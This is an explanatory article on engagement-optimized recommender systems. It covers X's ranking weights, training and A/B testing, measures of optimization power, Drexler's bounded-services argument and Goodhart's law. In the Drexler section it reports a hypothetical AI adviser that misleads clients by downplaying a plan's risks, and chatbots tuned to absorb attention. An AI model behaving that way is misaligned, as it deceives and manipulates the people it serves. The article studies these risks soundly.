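# Engagement-optimizing recommender systems: a narrow objective under strong optimization

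## How a recommender turns clicks and watch time into a feed

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items (videos, posts, songs, products) for a particular user. Recommender systems fill the home page of YouTube and the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, and they choose the next song when a playlist runs out. A large platform holds many millions of items and a phone screen has room for only a few, so nobody could work out by hand which ones suit each person. Companies instead train statistical models on records of what users did, and use the models' predictions to order the items.

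Many platforms build their feeds around engagement, meaning measurable behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and return visits. They cannot observe whether users' time on the app was worthwhile, so they use engagement as a proxy, a quantity they optimize in place of what they or their users really want. The resulting objective is narrow because it scores only a few measured outcomes of one task. Companies optimize it with large models, huge logs of behaviour and constant experiments on live users. People have long disputed whether this is good for users, and much of the dispute depends on details of how the systems work.

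### One request, step by step

The "For You" feed, the default tab on X (formerly Twitter), is a convenient example because the company has published code and documentation for it (X, 2026). When someone opens the tab, a server first fetches their recent engagement history and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts from a store called Thunder, which supplies recent posts from followed accounts, and a model called Phoenix, which searches everything else.

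The search relies on embeddings, lists of numbers arranged so that similar things get similar lists. One neural network turns the user's history into an embedding, and another does the same for each post. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and keeps the posts with the largest totals. Since a post's embedding does not depend on the user, a company can calculate it in advance, which makes it possible to search millions of posts with little compute. According to the blog post *X just open sourced its algorithm*, the search returns a few thousand candidates.

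Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from blocked or muted accounts. The remaining posts go to a second, more thorough part of Phoenix, a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) that X adapted from the Grok-1 language model. It uses the user's history to predict the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions on a post, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering on it, muting the author and reporting it. X designed the model so that a post's raw score does not depend on which other posts are in the batch.

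The system uses a weighted sum to combine the fifteen probabilities into one score per post, then adjusts that score. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a report for a Russian security news site, describes the configuration that X released in August 2026. In that configuration, each further post by the same author loses half its score, down to a floor of a quarter, and posts from accounts the user does not follow lose a quarter of theirs. Another component moves similar posts apart, which slightly lowers the total score. A final filter removes deleted posts, spam and gore. The app logs what it showed and what the user did, and engineers train the next version on those logs. The whole chain is the system's policy, the rule for choosing what to show based on the data it has about the user.

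The division between a crude search and a careful ranking is older than X's code. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) described the same two stages at YouTube. The first stage narrows millions of videos to hundreds, according to lecture slides of the same title (del Río, 2016).

### The weighted score

The ranking formula in X's documentation is short:

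score(post) = Σ w(a) × P(a)

Here a ranges over the possible actions, P(a) is the trained model's predicted probability that this user will take action a on this post, and w(a) is a weight chosen separately. At YouTube in 2019, engineers tuned the weights by hand, according to KDnuggets' *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video* (2019). That system predicted measures of both engagement and satisfaction, such as the rating a viewer would give.

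Suppose a friend's holiday photograph and a stranger's provocative claim about politics are both candidates for the top slot in a feed. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Photograph | Provocative claim |
|---|---|---|
| P(like) | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| P(reply) | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| P(report) | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Score with weights like 1, reply 1, report 0 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Score with weights like 1, reply 5, report 0 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
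| Score with weights like 1, reply 5, report −50 | 0.145 | 0.14 |

The photograph ranks first under the first set of weights. With the same user and the same predictions, raising the reply weight to 5 puts the claim first (any weight above 3 would do so), and adding a penalty for reports puts the photograph back on top.

In X's August release, the weights are 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link to share it elsewhere. "Not interested" has a weight of about −43, muting the author about −59 and a report −234. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* gives matching figures. The system multiplies each weight by the probability of that action, so rare actions need large weights to have a noticeable effect on the score. X's developers say the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. For a post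 with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.01% chance of a report, the possible like adds 0.05 to the score and the possible report subtracts about 0.023. Many readers ignored the probabilities, divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains the mistake, and X's developers also corrected it in a note they added to the code a day after the release.

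The weights are a poor guide to what a company considers important, but changes in them are informative. When Twitter first published ranking code in 2023, a like counted half as much as a retweet and a reply counted as much as 27 likes, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. In 2026 a like still counts half as much as a repost, but a reply counts only as much as five likes. The comparison is rough because the underlying model has changed. Nikita Bier, formerly X's head of product, described another adjustment in an August 2026 post quoted in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. He wrote that angry replies had been causing people to see more infuriating posts, so a month earlier the company had boosted the reply prediction fifteenfold for posts by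 friends. He says ragebait fell steeply as a result, but that claim rests on his word.

Doubling a post's score does not necessarily double its audience. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out that their reach could have grown by less or more than that, because a score only matters relative to those of competing posts and because users' reactions affect later scores. Measuring the actual change in reach would require an experiment on live users.

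### Training on the log, and testing on users

The probabilities come from training. Each row of the log records a user's situation, an item the system displayed and what followed, for instance whether the user liked it (y = 1) or did not (y = 0). Training adjusts the model's internal parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. For yes-or-no actions the standard loss on one row is

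−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where p is the predicted probability. If the model gave a like a 10% chance and the user did like the post, the loss is 2.30; if the user did not, it is 0.11. Averaged over billions of rows, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies.

The log contains reactions only to items that earlier versions of the recommender displayed, so the model has little data on posts they didn't show. This affects new authors most, because they have no history. Antipov describes a partial correction in X's code, which moves some recent posts by accounts with few followers up to around the fifteenth position, where they can collect reactions.

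YouTube's 2016 ranking model used a variant of the same loss that accounted for watch time. Covington and colleagues wanted to rank videos by expected watch time per impression (one display of a video to one user), because ranking by clicks favours misleading thumbnails. As *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* explains, they weighted each clicked impression in the training data by the seconds watched and gave each unclicked one a weight of 1. Suppose users click on 20 of 1,000 impressions of similar videos and watch each video for 300 seconds. The clicked impressions have a total weight of 6,000 and the others 980, so a model fitted to these weights learns odds of 6,000 to 980, or about 6.12. The true average is 6,000 seconds over 1,000 impressions, or 6.0 seconds per impression. When clicks are rare, the learned odds are close to expected watch time, so the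 system can rank by them directly.

A lower loss does not guarantee a better product, even by the company's own measures, so companies run A/B tests. They randomly assign users to the old or new version and compare the averages. Because assignment is random, any difference too large to be noise must come from the change. Suppose users average 31.0 minutes a day on the old version and 31.4 on the new, with a standard deviation of 40 minutes between users. With 10,000 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 0.57 minutes, so the gain could easily be chance. With a million in each, the standard error is about 0.06 minutes, and the gain is far too large to be noise. A platform with a very large user base can therefore detect and keep improvements of around one percent, and continue adding them for years.

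The training loss, the ranking score and the company metric that decides which version ships are different things, though people arguing about what "the algorithm" maximizes often confuse them. The training loss of a model like Phoenix measures how accurate its predictions are. Correctly predicting that nobody will like a post lowers the loss just as correctly predicting many likes does, so nothing at this stage pushes towards more likes. That pressure starts with ranking, when the system sorts the candidate posts by score and shows those at the top. Managers add to it more slowly when they compare versions on a metric such as daily watch time and discard those that do worse. A version can predict better than its predecessor and produce higher scores but still do worse on that metric in a live test.

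At YouTube in 2016, the training loss incorporated watch time, the score estimated it, and the online metric was watch time observed in A/B tests, according to *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017). At X the three are less closely aligned, and the published code does not show how managers decide what to launch. Elon Musk, the platform's owner, gave a hint in an announcement covered in Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. Musk described a new ranking model that better predicts viewing time and a new retrieval model that looks for posts people read to the end, and shared a chart of "daily user active seconds". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that nobody has independently verified the chart and that X has not disclosed how much influence the new models have.

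### The next response or the next month

A myopic recommender optimizes only the immediate response to the current recommendation. A long-horizon recommender optimizes the sum of responses over many future recommendations. If r₀ is the engagement that the present item produces and r₁, r₂ and so on are the engagement at later steps, the myopic system maximizes the expected value of r₀, and the long-horizon system maximizes the expected value of

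r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Setting γ to 0 gives back the myopic case.

A myopic recommender, which counts only immediate watch time, can choose a different video from one that also counts future visits. Suppose a sensational clip holds a viewer for 60 seconds and leaves a 50% chance of a visit tomorrow, while a useful tutorial holds the viewer for 40 seconds and leaves an 80% chance. The myopic system picks the clip. If a visit tomorrow is worth 100 seconds and counts in full, the longer-term system picks the tutorial, which scores 120 seconds (40 + 80) against the clip's 110 (60 + 50). Here the longer view favours the item that most people would call better, but it won't always do so, because it counts every effect of today's item on tomorrow's behaviour, including effects the viewer would not welcome.

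X's weighted score is myopic in form because it adds up predicted reactions to a single post. It can still account for later behaviour indirectly. The predicted chance that a user will follow the author is a proxy for future visits to that author's posts, and a company can choose the weights based on return visits during a month-long A/B test. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training a policy on the rewards that follow its choices, can directly optimize the sum of rewards over a longer period. *GR-LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes an intermediate case, the advertising system EGA-V2, which uses a reward model to estimate the expected cumulative reward of a whole sequence of ads.

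### The recommenders of 2025 and 2026

The largest recent change in recommender architecture borrows from language models. The classical design uses separate components for retrieval, filtering and ranking. *Quantized Inference for OneRec-V2* (2026) contrasts this with generative recommendation, in which one model does the whole job by generating the next item as a language model generates the next word.

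The recommender first needs a code for each item. *MiniOneRec* (2025) traces the usual method to TIGER, which turns the text of an item's title and description into an embedding and then compresses the embedding into a short code. To do this, it finds the closest entry in a table of reference vectors, subtracts that entry from the embedding, looks up the remainder in a second table, and so on. The numbers of the matching entries form the code, so a video might become 12–405–33, and videos on related subjects tend to share their first numbers. The recommender takes the codes of what a user has watched and generates, one number at a time, the code of what to show next.

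Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, uses such a model, called OneRec. According to *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025), OneRec runs at 10.6% of the cost of the multi-stage system it replaced and uses 28.8% of the available computing power, up from 11%. Training has two phases. The model first learns to predict what users went on to watch. A separate reward model then scores alternative recommendations, and Direct Preference Optimization shifts the recommender towards those that scored higher. Loss and score are less distinct in this second phase, because the training loss itself favours output that a model of user response rates highly. A network like Phoenix only predicts reactions, and a formula then chooses what to show, whereas OneRec is trained to make that choice itself.

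*OneRec* (2025), the company's own paper, reports that the model succeeded in online A/B tests but was weaker on interactions such as likes than on watch time. The paper lists balancing several objectives as future work. Merging the pipeline into one network evidently did not remove this problem, which hand-tuned weights used to address.

Other companies have added language models to an existing pipeline. LinkedIn uses embeddings from a large language model to find relevant posts by people a user does not follow, according to *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system* (Hutchinson, 2026). X kept its two stages and explicit weights, but claims to have replaced "every single hand-engineered feature" with a transformer that works from the user's history of actions.

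X discloses more about its objective than the other companies do. Its release of 13 August 2026 contains the working weights, the filtering rules and the code that trains and serves Phoenix. It includes synthetic data instead of real user logs, so outsiders can check the formula but cannot retrain the production model. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X also withheld the systems that use Grok to predict rule violations, so that spammers cannot learn to evade them. Kuaishou has published its architecture and training method, and names watch time and likes among the results it examines. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) is less specific. It announces that Facebook users can now type what they want to see more or less of, and that language models will combine these requests with what the system infers from likes, comments,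 viewing and "thousands of other signals". Meta gives no weights, so a user who asks for fewer celebrity videos cannot tell how much that request counts compared with an hour spent watching them.

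## Narrow scope and optimization power are separate properties

A narrow objective can come with weak or strong optimization. Optimization power is how strongly a process selects for high scores on its objective, however broad the task is. Consider a radio presenter who plays whichever of three records drew the most phone calls, and a streaming service that picks a song from a hundred million. Their objectives are about equally simple, but the streaming service selects far more strongly.

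Morris and colleagues similarly rate AI systems' performance separately from their generality, in a taxonomy described in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025). They class AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as "Virtuoso Narrow AI". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized the taxonomy for treating every system as either narrow or general, and proposed five levels based on the range of tasks a system masters. Performance is not quite the same as optimization power, though. Engineers can optimize a recommender very strongly for watch time and still produce one that is mediocre at finding videos people are glad they watched.

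### Four senses of "narrow"

Even a five-level scale measures only the number of tasks. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives the usual definition of narrow AI as AI trained for a specific task or family of tasks. A chess engine, a translation program and a recommender all fit this definition. But people who call a system narrow can mean at least four things: its objective has few terms, it can take few kinds of action, it knows little about the world, or its effects don't reach far. The three systems differ a lot in these respects.

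| | Chess engine | Translation system | Recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms in the objective | Win, draw or loss | Closeness to human translations | A few reactions or sales |
| Kinds of action | Legal moves | Text in another language | Choosing and ordering existing items |
| Knowledge of the world | The board and the rules | Broad | Getting broader |
| Reach of effects | Mostly the game | Readers of the translated text | What users see and do, and what authors make for them |

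A chess engine is narrow in all four senses, and chess has for decades been the standard example of great strength in a small domain. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an early superhuman system. Twenty years later, AlphaZero decisively beat the best existing chess program after less than a day of training. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues that superintelligence is not omnipotence, since AlphaZero could beat all the world's grandmasters working together but changed very little outside chess.

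A translation program can have very broad knowledge and still do only one narrow task. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler points out that a perfect translation program would need to understand sport, chemistry, cultural references and human motives. Its task would still be bounded, because it would only take in one string of characters and return another. In a talk of the same title, he called such a program a good example of a superintelligent system that is not an agent (Drexler, 2018).

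Recommenders have few terms in their objectives. *UniFormer* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Kuaishou, describes how short-video platforms decide what to show by predicting feedback such as clicks, likes, shares, comments and whether the viewer finishes the video. *OneTrans-V2* (2026) describes a shopping recommender from ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, that predicts whether the user will buy, how much the sale is worth and how new the product category is to that user. X predicts fifteen actions, which is a lot by industry standards but very few compared with everything a person might care about.

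A conventional recommender can also take only a few kinds of action. It cannot write a post, spend money or send anyone a message. But its catalogue may contain a billion items, many of them made by people who were trying hard to amuse, persuade or upset someone, so it can still show a particular user a huge range of things.

Recommender systems used to contain little general knowledge about the world. In the older designs that Chen and colleagues describe, most of the parameters sat in tables of embeddings, with a fairly small network on top. Such a model can learn that people who watch one video tend to watch another without any information about either video's content. Companies are now adding language models, which learn about politics, illness, embarrassment and much else from their training text. Examples include LinkedIn's use of language-model embeddings and Facebook's typed requests.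 *RecoGEM* (2026), a paper on running generative recommenders at scale, cites another example, PLUM, which adapts pre-trained language models for industrial recommendation. It is hard to tell from outside how much general knowledge the finished recommenders retain, but the trend is fairly clearly toward more of it.

A large platform's recommender has broad effects despite its narrow objective. It influences what a very large number of people read and watch, and people who make videos or write posts adapt their work to what gets shown. A recommender is also scored on what its users do, which is a difference from translation that counting tasks would miss. The translation systems Drexler describes learn from pairs of sentences, so nothing a reader does after seeing a translation affects the training score.

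### Bits of selection

A simple measure of optimization power comes from *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Rank the possible outcomes from worst to best, find the fraction that are at least as good as the one achieved, and take the base-2 logarithm of one over that fraction:

bits = log₂(1 / fraction of outcomes at least as good)

A system that picks the best of n options, with no ties, applies log₂(n) bits of selection, because only one option in n is at least as good as its choice. Picking the best of two is 1 bit, picking the best of 1,024 is 10 bits, and each doubling of the options adds one bit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later post on the same problem, gives the example of achieving the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so this is 2 bits.

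The formula is the same whether the options are chess moves, translations or videos, and whether the objective has one term or a thousand. It therefore measures optimization power separately from narrowness, though it has some weaknesses.

The number of bits depends on which set of options the post is compared with. The top post among 1,024 candidates represents 10 bits relative to those candidates, but many more relative to the whole catalogue, because an earlier stage discarded nearly everything. The measure uses only the ranking, so it doesn't reflect how much better one option is than another. If the best post would hold a user for 31 seconds and the runner-up for 30, the last bit of selection gains one second. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this by using the sizes of these differences, but the resulting measures depend on arbitrary choices, such as which outcome to include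 as the worst possible one.

Duplicates matter too. If half of 1,024 posts repeat one joke and the other half repeat another, picking the better joke is 1 bit of selection, not 10. A similar problem affects a stricter measure used for language models, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of a system's outputs has moved from where it started. Researchers often calculate it for best-of-n selection as

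ln(n) − (n − 1)/n

which for n = 1,024 comes to 5.93 in natural-log units, or about 8.6 bits. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this formula can be badly wrong. In its example, with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence can never exceed 1 bit, while the formula's answer grows without limit as n increases.

Comparing bits across different methods is also risky. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared best-of-n selection with reinforcement learning and found that reinforcement learning tended to raise the score less at the same KL divergence. A recommender combines training, ranking and product experiments, so there is no sensible way to add up the bits from all three into one figure. Bits work well for the ranking step but give only a rough idea of the other two.

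### Where the pressure comes from in a recommender

The easiest part of optimization power to count is the number of candidates per request. *OneTrans-V2* reports that industry systems typically narrow about a billion items to thousands of candidates, then to hundreds for the final ranking, within a few hundred milliseconds. Suppose the steps go from one billion items to 2,000, then 500, then the single item at the top. They can apply at most about 19, 2 and 9 bits of selection, or 30 in all. Someone who scrolls through 200 posts in an evening sees the results of 200 such selections.

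Thirty bits is an upper limit, because the early stages rely on crude estimates and discard many good items. *TransRetrieval* (2026) measured the share of items users interacted with that were among the 2,000 retrieved. On industrial data, this share rose from 46.4% with the smallest model tested to 65.7% with the largest, so even the largest missed about a third. The improvement was roughly log-linear, with each doubling of compute producing a similar gain.

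Training data and compute matter because a recommender selects on predicted engagement, and selecting hard on a poor prediction achieves little. Suppose the real appeal of 1,024 candidates to a user follows a bell curve. A system with access to the real values would pick an item about 3.25 standard deviations above the mean, on average. If the system instead relies on predictions that have a correlation of 0.3 with the real values, its top pick will average about 1 standard deviation above the mean. At a correlation of 0.6, it will average nearly 2, although the system applies the same 10 bits of selection to the predicted score in both cases. Doubling the number of candidates only raises the 3.25 to about 3.44, so in this example a company gains far more from better predictions than from a longer list.

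Recommenders train on very large datasets. *ROCS* (2026) reports results for three production systems, including one that ranks short videos. Each has a dataset of more than 100 billion training examples. Recommenders also keep learning after launch. Tencent's infrastructure supports continual training on new logs of user feedback, according to *TGR* (2026).

Companies have increased their use of compute along with data, helped by more efficient methods. The ranking model in *TGR* uses 20 times as much computation per sample as the one it replaced, yet the company can serve 30% more requests at peak on the same resources because the model processes the user's history once and scores all the candidates in a single pass. ByteDance's system shares the user's history across all three stages and handles 3.2 times as many requests as its predecessor on the same hardware budget. Companies can also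 put such savings into larger models, as engineers did with part of the computation they saved in the short-video system in *ROCS*.

A/B tests also select among versions of the whole system. In Kuaishou's tests, UniFormer increased watch time by 0.729% in the main app and 1.113% in Kuaishou Lite, and total time in the app by 0.102% and 0.260% respectively. ByteDance reports that OneTrans-V2 increased the value of goods sold by 9.74%. Picking the best of 16 versions would be only 4 bits of selection, far fewer than the ranking step applies to a single slot. But the winning version affects every user, and the next round starts from it. If a company found a hundred improvements of 0.102% each, and all of them lasted and compounded fully, time in the app would rise by almost 11%. A/B tests also select on what users did, so they can favour changes that work for reasons no engineer anticipated.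 Outsiders can't calculate the bits of selection without knowing how many versions lost, and papers usually report only the winner.

### Drexler's argument that optimization can constrain a system

Drexler argued that strong optimization can make a system less dangerous when its task is bounded. He expected advanced AI to arrive as a growing collection of services, each developed to do some task with limited time and resources, whereas many writers on AI risk had imagined a single superintelligent agent pursuing its goals across the world. He thought optimization power had a bad reputation because people usually discussed it together with open-ended objectives and weak limits on resources.

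Drexler argues that optimizing something for one purpose rules out most of the ways it could have been built. A race car, for example, can't carry a busload of passengers. Similarly, an efficient translation program will never plan a route for a vehicle, because the ability to plan routes would take up memory and computation without improving any translations. If developers penalize the use of resources, optimization removes such abilities. Stronger optimization leaves less capacity for anything outside the task, including the modelling and planning that a system would need to pursue a harmful scheme. Drexler writes that optimized components "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination", even in AI systems that build other AI systems.

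The argument requires that the objective be bounded in space, time and scope, and that the objective function penalize resource use and unintended effects that matter to people. Drexler considers these conditions natural for AI services.

When the objective is bounded, distant and long-term effects add nothing to the score, so the system is not optimized to produce them, though they may still happen by accident. Drexler's claim that stronger optimization will actively reduce unintended effects applies only when the objective penalizes them. Penalizing them requires estimating what they are and how much people would mind. He suggests training separate models to predict human approval and disapproval, using news, fiction, court records, advice columns and other evidence of how people react to what others do. The cost of computation is easier to deal with, and developers can set it higher than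 the real price if they want a smaller and more tightly focused system.

Optimization removes knowledge that is useless for a task and adds knowledge that helps, so Drexler expects better translation programs to know more about the world. He considers broad knowledge harmless in itself for many tasks, from driving cars to planning urban transport, but warns that similar understanding could create enormous risks if autonomous corporations used it to maximize profit without constraint. Knowing what holds people's attention helps a recommender with its task.

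### Drexler's own warnings

Drexler's argument about constraints mostly concerns what a system might do outside its task. Elsewhere in the report, he discusses systems that cause harm by doing their task well, and several of his examples resemble recommenders.

XiaoIce is a chatbot that Microsoft developed for users in China. Drexler says its training objectives included engaging people in supportive emotional relationships while maximizing the length of conversations, and that it did this very well and was continuing to learn. He uses it to illustrate a special risk of systems that act flexibly in the world of human information, where the possible harms range from political manipulation to "sheer absorption of human attention". Although XiaoIce's task is easy to state, Drexler treats it as more worrying than theorem proving or engineering design.

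He also warns about services that are harmful "yet welcomed by their targets". His examples from 2019 are AI that makes games more addictive, builds comfortable filter bubbles, or optimizes messages for appeal regardless of truth. He expects more advanced systems to have enormous scope for pleasing the people they harm. He doesn't offer a solution, and says limiting the damage raises questions of values and policy that may be intractable.

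His discussion of advice is more precise. Suppose an AI adviser suggests plans, and a rejected plan produces nothing. The expected result of suggesting a plan is

P(client accepts) × value of the plan if accepted

An adviser optimized for results is scored on a plan's value multiplied by its chance of acceptance. It can raise this score by finding better plans or by making the client more likely to say yes. In an invented example, one plan is worth 100 and has a 40% chance of acceptance when described honestly. Another is worth 70 and has an 80% chance because the adviser plays down its risks. The expected results are 40 and 56, so the adviser recommends the worse plan and misleads the client about it. Drexler's remedy is to optimize only for a plan's value if accepted. The first plan then scores 100 and the second 70, and manipulating the client doesn't raise the score. A feed ranked by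 predicted clicks has a different objective from either adviser because a click is a form of acceptance, and the feed is scored on acceptance itself.

Drexler does not think this remedy would work in every market. If developers compete and measure success by demand for their systems' output, the most appealing systems win whether or not their advice is good. He compares this to news, where the stories that attract the most attention are often false. Competition between products is also a selection process, and it can favour manipulative systems even if no developer intended to build one.

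He returns to the problem when he discusses AI that helps engineers with design, an application he is otherwise optimistic about. He values human oversight because it helps people get what they want, but says it isn't enough, since systems that provide what people think they want can still have bad outcomes. "Perversely seductive" behaviour might serve bad actors, or it might arise simply because developers are competing for market share. He compares it to news that goes viral regardless of truth and food that stimulates appetite regardless of health.

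## Why engagement and user value come apart under optimization

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark in 1975, while writing about monetary policy. For recommenders, the law implies that engagement may be a fairly good measure of user value (how worthwhile a user would judge an item on reflection) until a company starts optimizing strongly for engagement.

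### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several often operate at once, and all matter more as optimization power increases.

Regressional Goodhart happens because proxies are imprecise. Selecting items with high scores tends to favor items whose scores overstate their value. A recording of rain that plays while someone sleeps can log eight hours of watch time, so a list of the most-watched items will contain more such recordings than a random sample would. Suppose watch time equals a video's real value plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. On average, half of a top video's lead over the average video then comes from error. But the top scorer among 1,024 videos still has, on average, a real value about 2.3 standard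 deviations above the mean, so selecting by watch time still helps, though less than the scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest of the four types of Goodhart's law to address, since statistical methods can discount high scores that rest on noisy data.

The problem gets worse if very large errors are common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error, and finds only a weak effect when the errors follow a bell curve. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the effect can be strong, so that among the top-scoring items a higher score goes with a lower real value. A few recordings that play all night could produce such errors.

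Extremal Goodhart happens when optimization pushes a system into a range where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Suppose people who watch a service for 40 minutes a day are happier with it than people who watch for 20. The company might conclude that watch time measures satisfaction. But at five hours a day, the extra minutes come out of sleep and work, and the company could not have learned that from people who watched for 20 or 40 minutes.

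Causal Goodhart happens when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not depend on achieving the goal. People who enjoy a video often start another, so the number of videos in a session is evidence of enjoyment. If the company adds autoplay, which starts the next video without a click, the number goes up whether or not anyone enjoys the videos more, and it becomes weaker evidence of enjoyment. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher changing students' grades.

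In adversarial Goodhart, other people exploit the measure for their own goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. Creators on a platform similarly learn what the ranking rewards and tailor their videos and posts to it.

### Optimization that helps and then harms

In an invented example, a creator splits 10 units of effort between information i and arousal a, meaning whatever makes a post exciting or upsetting. Users want some of each, with diminishing returns:

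value = ln(i) + ln(a), where i + a = 10

The platform's proxy is a alone, because exciting posts get clicks.

| Arousal a | Information i | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

Raising arousal (a) from 1 to 5 makes a dull post livelier, which benefits users. Beyond 5, each added unit displaces information that was worth more. The proxy keeps rising, so a company that logs only a will see steady progress. Checking the proxy against user surveys might not reveal the problem. If all past posts had between 1 and 5 units of arousal, users would rank them in the same order as the proxy. Users are still better off at a = 8 than they were at the start, so a comparison with the original product would also look reassuring.

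Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate such a breaking point in advance, and that developers of general-purpose AI should therefore limit how far they optimize. The breaking point in the example is obvious only because the formula for value is known. A platform has no such formula, but it can look for a breaking point as it optimizes if it has another way to measure value.

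Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about proxies that leave things out. They describe the world by L attributes that a person cares about, and give an optimizer a proxy that depends on only J of them, where J is less than L. The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The person's utility is continuous and increases with every attribute. The proxy is continuous and increases with every attribute it includes.
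- Resources are limited. A continuous function C, which also increases with every attribute, must stay at or below zero.
- For any level of utility u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- The omitted attributes can fall low enough.
- The proxy never changes, and the optimizer eventually pushes it as high as it can go.

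Under these assumptions, optimization will eventually bring the person's utility down to any given level or below, however low that level is, if an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. This is true whichever attributes the designers leave out and whatever algorithm they use. Without the third assumption, the guarantee fails for some proxies.

A floor on information matters a lot in practice. In the example above, value falls without limit as information approaches zero. If every post had at least 2 units of information, optimization would stop at a = 8 with a value of 2.77, which is higher than the starting value of 2.20.

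Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply their model to a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. They leave out diversity, which is about as hard to measure as engagement quality, and well-being, which is much harder. If revenue and engagement quality start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at about 6.8 each, utility starts at 17.6. As the optimizer shifts resources to the first two, utility rises to 20, when all four equal 5. If it continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, utility falls to 14.1.

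The assumption that the proxy never changes fits real platforms least well. Engineers revise their objectives, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that revision can help. At each stage, the designers work out how much utility a person gains per unit of resources spent on each attribute, and build the proxy from the attributes with the highest gains. In the example with two attributes, this means rewarding arousal when it is below 5 and information when arousal is above 5. Utility then improves as long as some attributes matter more than others, but only if the optimizer doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough for the designers to react. The designers also need to know which attributes currently matter most, which is difficult when one of them is as hard to measure as well-being.

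### Creators who tailor their work to the ranking

The example treats the choice between information and arousal as if one optimizer controlled it. On a real platform, many creators make that choice in competition with each other. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this as a game. Each creator makes one post and chooses how much quality to put in and how many gaming tricks, such as a sensational headline. In the simplest version:

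engagement = quality + tricks

user's utility = quality − tricks / t + α

creator's cost = quality + γ × tricks

Here t is the user's tolerance for tricks, α is the value to the user of a post made with no effort, and γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so tricks take less effort than quality. The platform shows the post with the highest engagement among those that leave the user no worse off than doing something else, and creators want their posts to be shown.

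Suppose t and α are both 1 and tricks take no effort. A creator who puts in 0.5 units of quality can add 1.5 units of tricks before the user's utility reaches zero, for an engagement score of 2. A rival who makes an equally good post with fewer tricks loses the slot. Competition therefore leads creators to add tricks until the average user gets no utility from the visit. If the platform instead picked posts at random, creators would gain nothing from tricks and the user would get a utility of 1. By the theorem, engagement ranking is always worse for users than random recommendations when all users have the same tolerance and α is positive.

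The random feed does well only because effortless posts are worth seeing by assumption. On a real platform many of them would be spam, so this isn't a good argument for random feeds. The result also fails for some populations of users with differing tolerance. It does show, however, that a company can't evaluate a ranking rule by applying it to today's posts, because the rule affects what people will post next year.

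Ranking by engagement can reduce engagement itself. If users differ enough in their tolerance, each creator targets a small group and has little reason to invest in quality. Immorlica and colleagues construct a case in which ranking by quality would produce more engagement than ranking by engagement does. A company that cared only about engagement might prefer to rank by quality, if it could measure quality.

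Immorlica and colleagues also find that making tricks harder can lower the quality of what users see, because creators must spend more of their effort on tricks to stay competitive. They infer that platforms should publish their metrics, since secrecy makes tricks harder. On this view, X's release of its weights should improve the posts people see. But the result assumes that users are alike. When users vary, average quality can be very low even if tricks take no effort.

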